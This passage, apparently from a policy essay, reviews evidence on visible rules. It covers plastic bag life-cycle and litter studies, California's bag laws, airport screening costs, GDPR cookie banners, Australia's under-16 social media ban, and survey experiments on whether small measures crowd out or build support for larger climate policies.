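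The climate comparison between paper and plastic bags also depends on what happens to the waste. Paper in a landfill gives off methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, while plastic hardly breaks down there. Incineration can reverse the ranking, because the carbon in paper came recently from the air and the carbon in plastic came from oil or gas. The paper mill's fuel matters too. A country that burns its waste and runs its mills on renewable energy might reasonably prefer paper bags on climate grounds, while one that buries its waste and uses very thin plastic bags probably should not.

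The outcome depends heavily on how often people reuse a bag and how they dispose of it, while a ban on plastic bags changes the material. Shoppers and inspectors can see the material at the checkout, but not how many times a bag will be used. This is close to the situation in Mani and Mukand's model, where politicians favour whatever voters can judge most easily. One of the seven studies, from the United States, found that most consumers did not reuse their bags often enough to break even. A charge for each bag is just as visible as a ban but gives people a reason to bring an old one, so a visible measure can also encourage reuse. Life Cycle Initiative's *Addressing Single-Use Plastic Products Pollution using a Life Cycle Approach*, a summary of several UN reviews, takes the similar view that the larger problem is that products are single-use, whatever they are made of.

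### Other plastics

In *Replacing Plastics with Alternatives Is Worse for Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, Meng, Brandão and Cullen (2024) compared plastic with its substitutes in 16 uses, from soft drink bottles to cars and home insulation. The uses came from sectors that account for about 90% of the world's plastic. In their main analysis, which used American conditions in 2020, a plastic product had the lowest life-cycle emissions in 15 of the 16 uses.

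Two of the 15 uses where plastic had lower emissions were close to ties, because the substitutes for plastic water cups and milk containers themselves contained plastic. In the other 13, plastic's emissions were 10% to 90% lower than those of the next-best material, usually because plastic is lighter or takes less energy to make. Paper grocery bags, for example, caused more emissions than plastic ones because they weigh much more. Steel had lower emissions than plastic for industrial drums. Making a steel drum causes more emissions, but it lasts ten years, twice as long as a plastic one, and is usually recycled.

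The figure of 15 includes emissions saved while people use a product. A plastic fuel tank makes a car lighter, polyurethane insulation reduces heating, and plastic packaging keeps meat from spoiling. When Meng and colleagues counted only production, transport to shops and disposal, plastic had the lowest emissions in 9 of the 14 uses where the substitute contained no plastic. This smaller figure still favours plastic, though by a much narrower margin, and it is the better guide to bags and straws, which save no fuel or food.

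Their study is limited as a guide to policy because it covers only greenhouse gases and leaves out compostable products and, for lack of reliable data on reuse, reusable grocery bags. It therefore tests what happens when people replace a plastic item with one made of another material. A law that leads people to use fewer items could cut emissions even for uses where plastic emitted less than the alternatives. For most products, the researchers recommend using less plastic per item, making items last longer, recycling more and improving waste collection, but few voters would notice most of these changes.

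Whether paper or plastic straws have the lower climate impact can depend heavily on local conditions. In South Africa, where manufacturers make polypropylene from coal, one assessment found that paper straws had a lower climate impact than plastic ones. Elsewhere, plastic often does better than paper. BeverageDaily's *‘Sustainable’ drinking straws put to the test* (2025) reports a comparison in which paper straws were rated lower because making them takes 10 to 100 times as much water as making bioplastic ones. The researchers preferred a bioplastic straw that microbes help to make from captured methane, and it was also the lightest they tested.

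Disposal is also a problem for compostable straws. According to the preprint *Designing circular, sustainable, and non-persistent consumer plastic products*, sending them to landfill can multiply their warming effect by up to six. Customers can see that a café has switched to compostable straws, but the climate benefit depends on where a waste contractor sends them, which customers don't see.

The climate benefit of a reusable straw depends on washing. In the South African assessment, a steel straw breaks even on climate after 37 to 63 uses. In another assessment, washing a metal straw for a year produces more emissions than a year's supply of plastic ones. If that is right, the metal straw never breaks even, however often it is reused. Either way, the amounts are tiny. The second assessment put a year of plastic straws at about 0.08 kilograms of CO₂ equivalent, roughly the same as a single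 Danish carrier bag.

### A household's bags in proportion

By the Danish figures, a new plastic carrier bag adds 0.072 to 0.11 kilograms of CO₂ equivalent to a household's emissions, depending on whether it ends up lining a bin. A household that takes home five new bags a week, or 260 a year, would add 19 to 29 kilograms a year.

These bags would make up 1% of the household's emissions only if its total from all sources were less than 3 tonnes a year. Most households in rich countries emit several times as much. At an assumed total of 20 tonnes, the bags account for 0.09% to 0.14%, and twice as many bags would still account for less than 0.3%. The conclusion hardly depends on the exact number of bags or the household's total, and it agrees with that of Ekvall and colleagues.

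A household could easily undo the gain, because five to seven new cotton bags have about the same climate impact as all 260 plastic ones. Buying a cotton bag every couple of months because the others are at home saves nothing. A household that reuses the same few polyester bags for years saves nearly all of the 19 to 29 kilograms, but that is still about a tenth of one percent of a 20-tonne total.

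Meng and colleagues cite an estimate that plastics as a whole cause about 4.5% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, so a measure that made packaging, building materials and textiles a little more efficient could reduce emissions far more than any rule about checkout bags.

### Litter

The Danish study's most serious limit for judging bag laws is that it leaves out litter. That may be reasonable for a Danish agency advising Danish supermarkets, since Denmark collects and burns its household waste. But the result is not a reasonable guide for a coastal city where bags block drains or wash out to sea, or a reasonable argument against a law that aims to keep bags off beaches.

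Like the Danish study, the British government's environment agency left litter out of its assessment of carrier bags, though the agency said people should take it into account, according to the trade magazine FoodBev. Only a minority of the seven studies in the UN review dealt with litter, and those considered only how it looks. Methods for including litter are still under development, according to the review. Analysts have no agreed measure of harm to animals or the build-up of plastic fragments to report alongside kilograms of carbon dioxide.

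In a Spanish study that Ekvall and colleagues reviewed, the ranking of bags on litter was roughly the reverse of their ranking on the other impacts. The thin plastic bag did well on most measures but worst on litter. Ekvall and colleagues add that the case against plastic bags is stronger in countries with poor waste collection, where more bags become litter.

The climate argument against bag bans is weak because the emissions involved are small. If swapping thin plastic bags for paper doubled a household's bag emissions, it would add 19 to 29 kilograms a year, about a tenth of one percent of the household's 20-tonne total. A modest reduction in litter, like the one Papp and Oremus measured on American shorelines, might well be worth that increase, so a ban could have been a sensible choice for a legislature that wanted cleaner beaches.

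## Field studies of visible rules in force

Volunteers who clean American shorelines list every item they pick up, and Papp and Oremus used those lists to test whether bag laws keep bags off beaches. They found 611 bag policies that towns, counties and states had adopted between 2008 and 2023. Of these, 182 took effect from 2017 onwards in places where volunteers had held cleanups. The researchers divided the map into squares about 11 kilometres across and worked out what share of the litter in each square was plastic bags, year by year from 2016 to 2023. Then they compared the places that adopted a policy with places that had none:

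effect = (change in bags' share where a policy began) − (change over the same years where none did)

Suppose bags rise from 4% to 7% of the litter on a beach with no policy, and from 4% to 5.5% on one where a ban has begun. By the formula, the ban reduced the share of bags by 1.5 points, even though the share rose on both beaches. Across the country, too, the share rose both with and without bag laws, though much less with them. Bags averaged 4.5% of items over the whole period but 6.7% in 2023. Using five statistical methods, Papp and Oremus estimate the difference at 25 to 47% of the 4.5% average, or between one and two fewer bags in every hundred items.

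The result held up under several checks. The shares of bottles, straws and food containers, which a bag law should not affect, did not fall. Places that later adopted a policy showed no sign of a different trend beforehand. The result also held when the researchers left out neighbouring postcodes, in case shoppers or litter crossed the boundary. The effect grew over the first five years of a policy.

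Nearly all the gain came from places where bags had been most common, averaging 13.2% of the items before the policy. Where bags had made up less than 2.9%, the laws made no detectable difference. Partial bans, which cover only thin bags, had the smallest and least certain effect. Places with bag laws also had 30 to 37% fewer cleanups in which volunteers recorded an entangled animal, but those data are so noisy that the true effect could be zero. Volunteers choose where to hold cleanups, and nobody knows what fraction of all bag litter ends up in those places.

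### What shoppers bought instead

When a rule restricts an activity, some of that activity may shift to a close substitute that the rule does not cover. Economists call this *leakage*. The economist Rebecca Taylor measured it in California, where many towns and counties banned thin plastic bags before the state did. These local laws also made stores charge for paper bags (Taylor 2017, a preliminary version of the work). Because the bans began at different times for reasons that had little to do with shopping habits, she could compare stores under a ban with stores that did not yet have one. Her data came from the checkout scanners of 546 retailers, according to a summary by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school.

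*Bag leakage* (2019) found that bans on plastic carryout bags eliminated 40 million pounds of them a year, but shoppers bought 12 million more pounds of bin bags. Sales of small bin bags rose by 120%, medium ones by 64% and tall ones by 6%. Before the bans, people had reused 12 to 22% of their free carryout bags as bin liners.

The leak was therefore 30% by weight, more than the share of bags that people had been reusing, because bought bin bags are heavier. If the reused carryout bags were of average weight, each pound of them was replaced by 1.4 to 2.5 pounds of bin bags. A second Californian study, described in the University of Georgia's *Plastic bag bans may drive other bag sales*, found a similar pattern. Sales of 4-gallon bin bags rose by 55 to 75% and of 8-gallon ones by 87 to 110%, while sales of the 13-gallon size common in kitchens barely changed.

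*It's in the bag?*, which also relies on the staggered timing of the local bans, found that sales of food to eat at home fell by 1.8%, as some spending moved to restaurants, which hand out their own bags, and to unregulated grocers.

Even so, the local bans cut Californians' plastic use by about 28 million pounds a year after subtracting the bin bags, so leakage offset only part of the reduction.

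### California's thick bags

The statewide law of 2014 did much worse at reducing plastic use because it still allowed stores to sell thicker bags, the closest substitute for the banned ones. The law treated a bag as reusable if it was at least 2.25 thousandths of an inch thick. An ordinary thin bag is about half a thousandth thick, so a thick bag of the same size contains four or five times as much plastic. Plastic use could fall only if shoppers took home about a fifth as many bags as before, but they took home more than that.

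The 47% rise in bag waste was from 157,385 tons in 2014 to 231,072 tons in 2021, according to Voice of San Diego's *California is trying to fix its failed plastic bag ban* (2024). The increase, about 74,000 tons, is roughly five times the 14,000 tons or so that the local bans in Taylor's study saved each year. The law did not cause all of the increase. In the spring of 2020 California suspended the ban for 60 days, and many stores stopped customers from bringing their own bags for fear of infection.

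Blakespear's bill, SB 1053, removed the exemption in 2024, effective January 2026. The legislature took ten years to correct a flaw that measuring the bags' thickness would have revealed on the first day. Full bans reduced litter more reliably than partial ones in Papp and Oremus's data, so beaches should have less litter. The change also has drawbacks, since shoppers who forget their bags now get paper ones and still need bin liners.

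### Charges compared with bans

Papp and Oremus found that charges reduced shoreline litter much more than bans did. They call this only suggestive, because few places have charges and several of those are inland, where the litter is on rivers and lakes.

There is good reason to expect a charge on every kind of disposable bag to cut bag use more than a ban on thin bags. A ban pushes shoppers to whatever the law leaves out, such as thicker bags, while a broad charge leaves them no cheaper substitute at the checkout. Papp and Oremus cite earlier studies of American checkout data in which charges cut the total number of bags more than narrow bans did. They also cite falls in bag use after charges in England, Scotland, Wales and Buenos Aires. In South Africa the fall was temporary. Charges don't solve the bin liner problem, though, because households that stop taking bags home still need bin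 liners.

### Where the field studies and life-cycle assessments disagree

Both kinds of evidence indicate that heavier substitutes are worse than the bags they replace unless people reuse them. Taylor's data also correct the assessments on how often people reuse plastic bags as bin liners. In The Conversation's *Plastic bag bans can backfire if consumers just use other plastics instead*, she cites a British government estimate that a cotton bag needs 131 uses to have a lower climate impact than a plastic bag, or 327 if the plastic bag is reused as a bin liner. If people reuse only 12 to 22% of plastic bags this way, as in California, the average is about 140 to 150 uses. The Danish researchers' main comparison credits the plastic bag for this second use, so it makes plastic bags look better than they would in California.

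The disagreement is over what a ban is worth, which depends on the aim it is judged by. The 12 million pounds of bin bags in Taylor's study are a serious loss if the aim is to use less plastic, but they hardly matter if the aim is to clean up beaches, since people put bin bags in the bin for collection.

| Yardstick | Thin-bag ban with a charge for paper | Ban that exempts thick bags |
|---|---|---|
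| Bags on shorelines | Clear improvement where bag litter was common | Small and uncertain improvement |
| Weight of plastic | Falls, with about 30% of the saving lost to bin bags | Rose in California |
| Climate | Too small to matter, possibly worse | Worse unless shoppers reuse the thick bags |

The exemption for thick bags is the only rule that does badly in every row. Whether an ordinary ban does well depends on which row a legislature cares about.

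### Airport screening

Passengers can see most of the airport screening process, but not how often it works. The United States government tests this by sending undercover staff through checkpoints with mock weapons and explosives. In 2015, reporters learned that Department of Homeland Security testers had got these items through in 67 of 70 attempts. Press reports put the failure rate at around 80% in a 2017 round of tests.

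Seventy attempts is a small sample, but even with a generous allowance for chance, screeners would have caught only about one in eight. A better defence of the screening is that the testers knew the procedures and an ordinary attacker might not. The tests also don't measure how many people the checkpoint deterred from trying. Screeners do find thousands of guns a year in hand luggage, though many owners say they forgot the gun was in the bag.

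Mark Stewart and John Mueller (2008), in *A Risk and Cost-Benefit Assessment of United States Aviation Security Measures*, compared two measures adopted after the September 2001 attacks. Air marshals, armed officers who fly in plain clothes, cost about $900 million a year, or $180 million per life saved. Reinforced cockpit doors cost about $40 million a year, or $800,000 per life saved. American regulators often consider $1 million to $10 million per life saved reasonable.

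These figures imply that the doors save 50 lives a year and the marshals five. Nobody can count hijackings that did not happen, so both numbers depend on the researchers' judgement of how much of the risk each measure removes. But the gap in cost per life saved is so wide that even a large error would not close it. If marshals saved ten times as many lives as Stewart and Mueller assumed, each life saved would still cost $18 million.

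Screening can also lead to deaths. American airports began screening all checked baggage at different dates in 2002, which let Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon (2007) compare airports before and after the change. In *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures on the Demand for Air Travel*, they found that baggage screening cut passenger numbers by about 6%, and by 9% at the fifty busiest airports. Replacing private checkpoint staff with federal ones had little effect. Some of the lost passengers drove instead, which is much more dangerous than flying, and the researchers estimated that this caused about 130 extra road deaths in the last three months of 2002.

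If that rate had lasted, baggage screening would have needed to prevent an attack on the scale of September 2001 roughly every six years just to break even. The rate may well have fallen, since queues shortened as airports got used to the machines. The fall in passengers was observed, but the number of deaths is a calculation that depends on how many of those passengers drove instead of staying at home.

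Airport security is not a clear-cut example of drift. Airlines had fitted reinforced cockpit doors by 2003, so the visible measures did not displace this cheap and effective one. The waste was the amount of money spent on the visible measures.

### Cookie banners

One of Europe's most visible rules requires websites to ask visitors for permission before storing cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people from site to site. The requirement comes from an older privacy directive, and the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, raised the standard for consent.

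*The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) examines how consent rules affected online tracking. It uses records from a company that tracks visitors to many online travel sites, some in the European Union and some outside it, and compares the two groups before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. The number of people the company could see in Europe fell by 12.5%, but those who remained were about 8% easier to track. This is probably because privacy-minded people had previously deleted their cookies, so each of them appeared in the data as several short-lived visitors. Once they could refuse tracking outright, they disappeared from the data, leaving a clearer record of everyone else.

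The rule benefited about one visitor in eight by giving them a real way out. This evidence covers only one industry in the first months of the law, and the researchers observed only what a single company could track.

Many cookie banners do not offer the choice that the law requires. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular British sites with banners from the five leading suppliers and judged that only 11.8% met minimal legal requirements. In their experiment with 40 people, removing the refusal button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. In *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (2020), Célestin Matte, Nataliia Bielova and Cristiana Santos found 141 sites that recorded consent before the visitor had chosen anything and 27 that recorded it after the visitor had refused.

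Consent banners are an unusually pure form of paper compliance, because the banner is both the document and the visible sign of compliance. A regulator can check in seconds whether a site has a banner, but somebody has to inspect the data the site sends to find out whether it follows the visitor's choice. A banner without a refusal button produces consent but little evidence of what visitors want.

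### Australia's age limit for social media

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. The regulator, eSafety, considered that the law covered ten platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat. Children and parents face no penalties, but companies could initially be fined up to A$49.5 million.

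eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026), a January press release from the regulator, reports that companies restricted 4.7 million accounts in the first half of the previous December. That is more than two accounts for each of Australia's roughly two million children aged 10 to 15. The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) reports that Meta alone, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had removed 1,536,000 accounts by December 2026.

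A count of removed accounts leaves out the accounts that remain and the new ones that children open, so finding out about those requires asking the children. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15, and their parents, shortly before the law took effect and again in March and April 2026. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) followed 408 teenagers over about the same period.

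| Measure | Before | About three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Has an account on a restricted platform, ages 10–15 (eSafety) | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks, ages 10–15 (eSafety) | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media (eSafety) | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Uses social media daily, ages 12–13 (Barnes and colleagues) | 51% | 49% |
| Uses social media daily, ages 14–15 (Barnes and colleagues) | 78% | 69% |
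| Uses social media daily, ages 16 and over (Barnes and colleagues) | 80% | 89% |

Account ownership fell by a fifth, but use hardly changed. Children can watch content on many platforms without logging in, or borrow a relative's account. Some activity shifted to other services. More children used Pinterest, which eSafety did not count as restricted, and Reddit, which it did. They also sent messages and played online games more often.

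Children seldom needed sophisticated workarounds to keep their accounts. Of those who still had an account, 50.2% told eSafety that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% that they had listed their age as 16 or over, and 18.2% that an age check had got their age wrong. In Barnes and colleagues' sample, only 2 to 3% of the under-16s used a virtual private network or similar tool to disguise their location.

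The regulator's survey has no comparison group, so it cannot separate the law's effect from the effects of the season or of children growing older. It also relies on children's own reports. eSafety was evaluating a policy it enforces, although Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped design the work and reviewed it.

Barnes and colleagues tried to solve the first problem with a *regression discontinuity*, which compares people just below and just above a threshold. Teenagers a month short of 16 differ little from those a month past it, except that the law applies only to the younger group. A sudden jump in social media use at the sixteenth birthday would therefore be an effect of the law.

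The researchers found no jump in daily use at the threshold. The estimated difference in the probability of daily use was 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −92 to +83 points. That interval covers almost every possible result, from the ban ending daily use to greatly increasing it. The estimate came from 49 teenagers below the threshold and 38 above it. The researchers had planned for a sample large enough to detect a gap of 45 points, which would be an extraordinary effect for any law in three months. Headlines reported that the ban had no effect, but this part of the study could not have detected a modest one.

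The simpler figures in the table are more suggestive. Daily use fell by about 8 points among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose by about 9 among those 16 and over, a 17-point difference in the direction the law intended. Half of that difference comes from a rise among roughly 100 older teenagers, which could have many causes, and the researchers did not plan this comparison as their test. The volunteers were also unrepresentative, since two thirds lived in New South Wales and most joined through parents who answered an invitation. Still, the data fit a small reduction better than none.

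More recent evidence is less encouraging. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a study in JAMA Pediatrics of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15. By July 2026, 57 of them had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one. Their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024. The sample is small and the two groups were surveyed more than two years apart, so the study cannot show how much teenagers would have used social media without the law. But it suggests that platforms had not stopped many under-16s from keeping or opening accounts seven months after the ban took effect.

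The law seems to have changed opinion more than behaviour. The share of children who agreed that most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, according to eSafety, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. Parents often say that they cannot refuse a child what every classmate has, so these changes may matter. But more parents had also lost track of what their children were doing, perhaps because they assumed that the law had dealt with it, the kind of reassurance Edelman described.

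Defenders of Australia's ban blame enforcement. In a commentary quoted in Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia’s Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily*, the researcher Amrit Kaur Purba wrote that "legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing one." Barnes and colleagues cite evidence from Britain that gives this some support. Visits to pornographic websites there fell by 30 to 50% after the country required age checks, although subscriptions to virtual private networks also surged, so some people may still be visiting the sites undetected.

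Australia's government has drawn the same conclusion, and in June it said it would double the maximum fine for tech firms under its social media ban for children (The Straits Times, *Australia toughens kids' social media ban, doubles potential penalties for tech firms*, 2026). The regulator had singled out five platforms for possible enforcement in March, but its commissioner told the Senate in May that it had not made a final decision on whether they were taking reasonable steps (EconoTimes, *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts*, 2026). Opponents have challenged the ban in the country's highest court, which began hearing their case in November (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026).

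Better enforcement would reduce the number of children with accounts, but there is less evidence that this would improve their health, which is the policy's purpose. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, note that reviews have found only small associations between social media use and adolescents' mental health, though they accept that some platform features may harm younger teenagers. In eSafety's survey, most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, as one would expect after three months in which most of them carried on as before. The survey will continue for two years.

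### When promises to self-police are kept

Like many safety rules, the Australian law leaves the details to the companies it regulates, which must work out how to keep children off their platforms. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied when companies act on such a responsibility, following American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some of the plants had promised to police themselves under an Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduces penalties for companies that look for, report and correct their own violations.

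Short and Toffel treated the promise as a symbol and asked whether better compliance followed. Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record of compliance were the least likely to follow through.

Short and Toffel argue that steady surveillance supports the people inside a company who want to obey the law, whereas a company that makes a promise under direct threat is mostly trying to make the threat go away. This is how they reconcile the first two findings, which may look inconsistent because inspections are a kind of threat. They conclude that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

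The plants chose whether to make the promise, so those that did may have differed from the rest in ways the data do not capture. Air pollution is also easier to inspect than most conduct, because a regulator can measure what leaves a chimney. The surveillance that made these promises work would be harder to carry out where inspectors have no such measurement.

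## Survey experiments on whether small measures help or hurt larger ones

A rule that does little about a problem can still change what voters want next. If a bag ban makes people feel that plastic has been dealt with, they may lose interest in a stronger law, an effect known as *crowding out*. In *crowding in*, a small measure makes people more willing to accept a larger one. Field studies rarely detect either effect because nobody can observe what the same voters would have wanted without the small measure, but survey experiments can detect both, at least in people's opinions.

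### What people think works

In 2010 Shahzeen Attari and colleagues asked 505 Americans for the most effective thing they could do to save energy. Most named ways of cutting back, such as turning off lights, while experts recommended more efficient equipment. When the respondents judged 15 specific activities, they slightly overestimated the energy involved in the small ones and badly underestimated it in the large ones.

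Seth Wynes and Kimberly Nicholas estimated in 2017 that a return transatlantic flight emits about 1.6 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent per passenger. By the Danish figures, a household that takes home five new plastic bags a week would need 55 to 84 years to cause the same emissions.

The public still misjudges which personal actions save the most carbon. In *Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors*, Goldwert, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,300 Americans to rank 21 actions by how much carbon each saves. People placed recycling and efficient appliances far too high, and skipping a long flight or not getting a dog too low. In the researchers' ranking, thorough recycling came second from the bottom and skipping one transatlantic flight came second from the top. These errors held across political views, ages, incomes and education levels.

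People seem to misjudge policies in a similar way. In American experiments published in 2019, respondents thought that automatically enrolling households in renewable electricity, with the right to opt out, would be about as effective as a carbon tax of $40 a ton, although the tax would cut emissions far more. Graduates of a public policy school rated the enrollment scheme slightly higher than the tax. Tallent and colleagues' French respondents thought that making ministers travel by train would cut emissions more than lowering the motorway speed limit.

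These surveys suggest that many real voters, unlike those in Mani and Mukand's model, believe that small measures have large effects. Public pressure would then favor recycling and bag rules even if every voter sincerely wanted lower emissions. But Tallent and colleagues suspect that people who like a measure persuade themselves that it works, so the preference may partly cause the belief.

### Small steps that lower support

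After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Japan ran a national campaign to save electricity. In *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), Seth Werfel used the campaign to test whether saving energy at home reduces support for climate policy. He asked about 12,000 people in Japan whether they supported a higher tax on carbon emissions, according to Stanford University's *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017). Half of the surveys included a checklist where people ticked the energy-saving things they did. Those who got the checklist were about 13% less likely to support the tax.

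Werfel argues that the list made people feel they had done enough and that the government should not make them do more. Several follow-up surveys fit this explanation. A checklist with only one very easy action had no effect. When Werfel sent the full checklist to about 200 people who had not seen it before, those who ticked the most boxes turned most strongly against government action. He also tested whether people opposed the tax because the list made them feel virtuous, but the result was inconclusive.

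In one variation, people who ticked a box saying that recycling was important were 15% less likely to support the tax. The effect was largest among those who said they cared most about the environment, who are also the people most likely to campaign for a stronger law.

Werfel randomised the reminder, not the energy saving, so his experiment shows what happens when people are reminded of their saving just before a question about tax. He warned against applying the result to committed environmentalists who also campaign for government action. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) reports the same effect in farming, where researchers prompted people to think about cheap ways to cut emissions before asking about national climate policy.

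Goldwert and colleagues found that teaching people which personal actions save the most carbon made them more willing to take those actions, but less willing to vote for pro-climate candidates or join a march. The lesson covered only personal actions. A week later, people still ranked the actions more accurately, but the overall shift in what they were willing to do had faded.

A bag ban is a policy, however, so the most relevant experiments are those that test how offering one policy affects support for another. In the first of the 2019 experiments, 201 people made a hypothetical decision on the $40 carbon tax. Of those who could choose only the tax or nothing, 70% chose the tax. Of those who could also choose the green electricity scheme, either alone or with the tax, 55% chose the tax. When the researchers repeated this with about 400 people, support for the tax was 72% without the scheme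 on offer and 63% with it, a difference small enough that it might have been due to chance.

Offering the green electricity scheme alongside the carbon tax cut support for the tax from 45% to 26%. To test whether people simply dislike passing two policies at once, the researchers offered some people a different second policy, which enrolled workers in a pension plan by default. Support for the carbon tax stayed at 44%. A small measure also reduced support for a larger one outside climate policy. When people decided first on default pension enrolment, 41% then supported expanding Social Security, the American state pension, compared with 59% when the question about Social Security came first.

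Experts showed the effect too. The researchers surveyed 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held a job in which they influenced policy. Support for the carbon tax was 76% among those who considered it first and 59% among those who considered the green electricity scheme first. The effect averaged a modest 0.30 standard deviations across all the environmental experiments, but in one experiment it turned a 61% majority for the tax into a 43% minority.

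The last experiment suggests a remedy. Support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the scheme first. When the researchers added that the scheme would have only a small effect on total emissions, support for the tax rose to 72%, and the scheme stayed about as popular. Telling people that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes worked equally well. So a legislature could perhaps pass a small measure without losing support for a large one if it were candid about how little the small one would do, though politicians who want credit for the small measure have little reason to be candid.

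Companies can use small voluntary measures to avoid regulation. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental rules. All three were less inclined to seek strict regulation after learning that companies had adopted fairly modest voluntary programmes. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined, perhaps because a company that stays out gives people an obvious reason to want a law.

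*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that self-regulation can be cheaper to run than public regulation, so replacing one with the other may sometimes benefit society. But the gain may be smaller than a law would bring, and it depends on companies meaning what they promise. Short and Toffel found this to be least likely among plants with poor records.

People may also have limited attention. In Hagmann, Liao and colleagues' *Costly Distractions* (2023), 1,800 people took part in two experiments on climate change, retirement savings and public health. Some read about policies aimed at individuals, such as awareness campaigns, and others about taxes and mandates. The first group was more likely to propose further policies aimed at individuals, to hold individuals responsible for the problem, and to donate to a group that educates individuals rather than one that seeks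 wider reforms. If this is right, a visible rule aimed at individuals may hurt a larger policy by keeping attention on individuals, even if nobody thinks the rule is enough.

### Gestures that raise support

Tallent and colleagues found the opposite in France. They first surveyed 2,010 people about two restrictive measures: lowering the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 km/h, and banning domestic flights where a train takes less than five hours. Respondents rated an invented government announcement on a four-point scale from total disagreement to total agreement. The researchers expressed each effect as a percentage of the scale's full range.

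The Hertie School's *Symbolic measures boost support for ambitious climate action* (2026) found that support for a speed limit rose by 19.8% of the scale when the announcement also required ministers to travel by train, and by 16.5% when it instead banned private jets. The share in favour rose from 49% to 75% with the train rule and to 74% with the jet ban. Support for a flight ban rose less, by 7% of the scale with the train rule and 3.5% with the jet ban. Tallent and colleagues think this is because more people drive than fly, so the flight ban met less opposition in the first place.

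The researchers then interviewed 63 people in 53 sessions to find out why such gestures matter. Many people resented paying for a transition while politicians and the rich carried on as usual. A small-town mayor who had made efforts of his own wanted limits on private jets even if they caused only 0.5% of emissions, saying that their small share was "not the problem."

The second survey, of 3,300 people, repeated the speed limit experiment and added one on a carbon tax. The new experiment paired the tax with a gesture, a yearly parliamentary debate on an environmental measure proposed by citizens. Some respondents saw only the gesture, and others saw an announcement that ruled out one half of the package. The table shows how much support for each version differed from support for the costly measure alone.

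| What the government announced | Speed limit, with trains for ministers | Carbon tax, with a yearly debate |
|---|---|---|
| Both measures | +16.5% of the scale | +10.1% |
| Costly measure, gesture ruled out | −7.9% | Slight rise |
| Gesture only | +41.3% | +44.7% |
| Gesture, costly measure ruled out | Large rise, but less than for the gesture only | +38.6% |

Tallent and colleagues conclude that the gesture changes what the more burdensome measure means to people, but their results may not require such a change. Respondents rated each announcement as a whole, so a popular rule could raise the package's score without changing anyone's opinion of the speed limit. If people had simply averaged their opinions of the two measures, the speed limit package would have gained about 21% of the scale and the carbon tax package about 22%. The actual gains were smaller.

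The best evidence for the researchers' interpretation is that support fell when the government ruled out trains for ministers, even though the speed limit had not changed. But an announcement that ministers will keep flying is itself unpopular, and the same test for the carbon tax produced a slight rise in support, which the researchers had not expected. Respondents also thought the packages fairer and the government more serious about climate change, but these answers, too, were about the whole announcement.

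For a government trying to pass a package, the distinction may not matter much. If three quarters of voters accept a speed limit together with a rule for ministers, the speed limit becomes law and reduces emissions. The danger is that the government stops at the gesture. Among respondents, 92% supported the ministers' rule on its own, and 85% supported the yearly debate. Promising the debate while ruling out the carbon tax was also far more popular than the tax. A politician who wanted only approval would therefore announce the gesture and drop the rest, and respondents would have judged that announcement the most effective.

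### Substitutes and packages

The American and French results conflict less than they seem to. In the first carbon tax experiment, people could choose the green electricity scheme without the tax, while the French respondents had to accept or reject the announcement as a whole. An easy measure reduces support for a costly one when people can choose it separately, and increases that support when the two come as a package. On this view, the effect of a small rule depends largely on whether a legislature passes it in the same law as the large one or passes it alone and promises the rest for later.

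The two groups of studies also used different gestures. A green electricity scheme, a list of household savings or a company's voluntary programme suggests that the problem is shrinking with little sacrifice from anyone, whereas a rule for ministers suggests that the people imposing a burden will share it. Tallent and colleagues draw this distinction when they contrast their results with those of Malhotra and colleagues, in whose study companies chose their own mild commitments. In France, the gestures came from the government, and two of the three imposed rules on powerful people whom many voters distrust.

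*Stories of intentional action mobilise climate policy support and action intentions* compared short stories about someone whose behaviour helped the environment. When the person helped on purpose, readers' support for climate policy averaged 4.53 on a seven-point scale, against 4.22 for a control story. When the person wanted status or had helped by accident, support was no higher than for the control story. So an example seems to help mostly when people think it is sincere.

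A sincere example could also reduce the sense of urgency. In *Climate policy support as a tool to control others' (but not own)*, Kukowski, Bernecker and colleagues (2022) found in two studies, of 610 and 270 people, that those who believe others are doing too little tend to support climate policy more. Rules that make others seem to be doing more might weaken that belief. An experiment would settle the matter if it offered French voters a free choice of the speed limit, the ministers' rule, both or neither, as the American researchers did with their tax.

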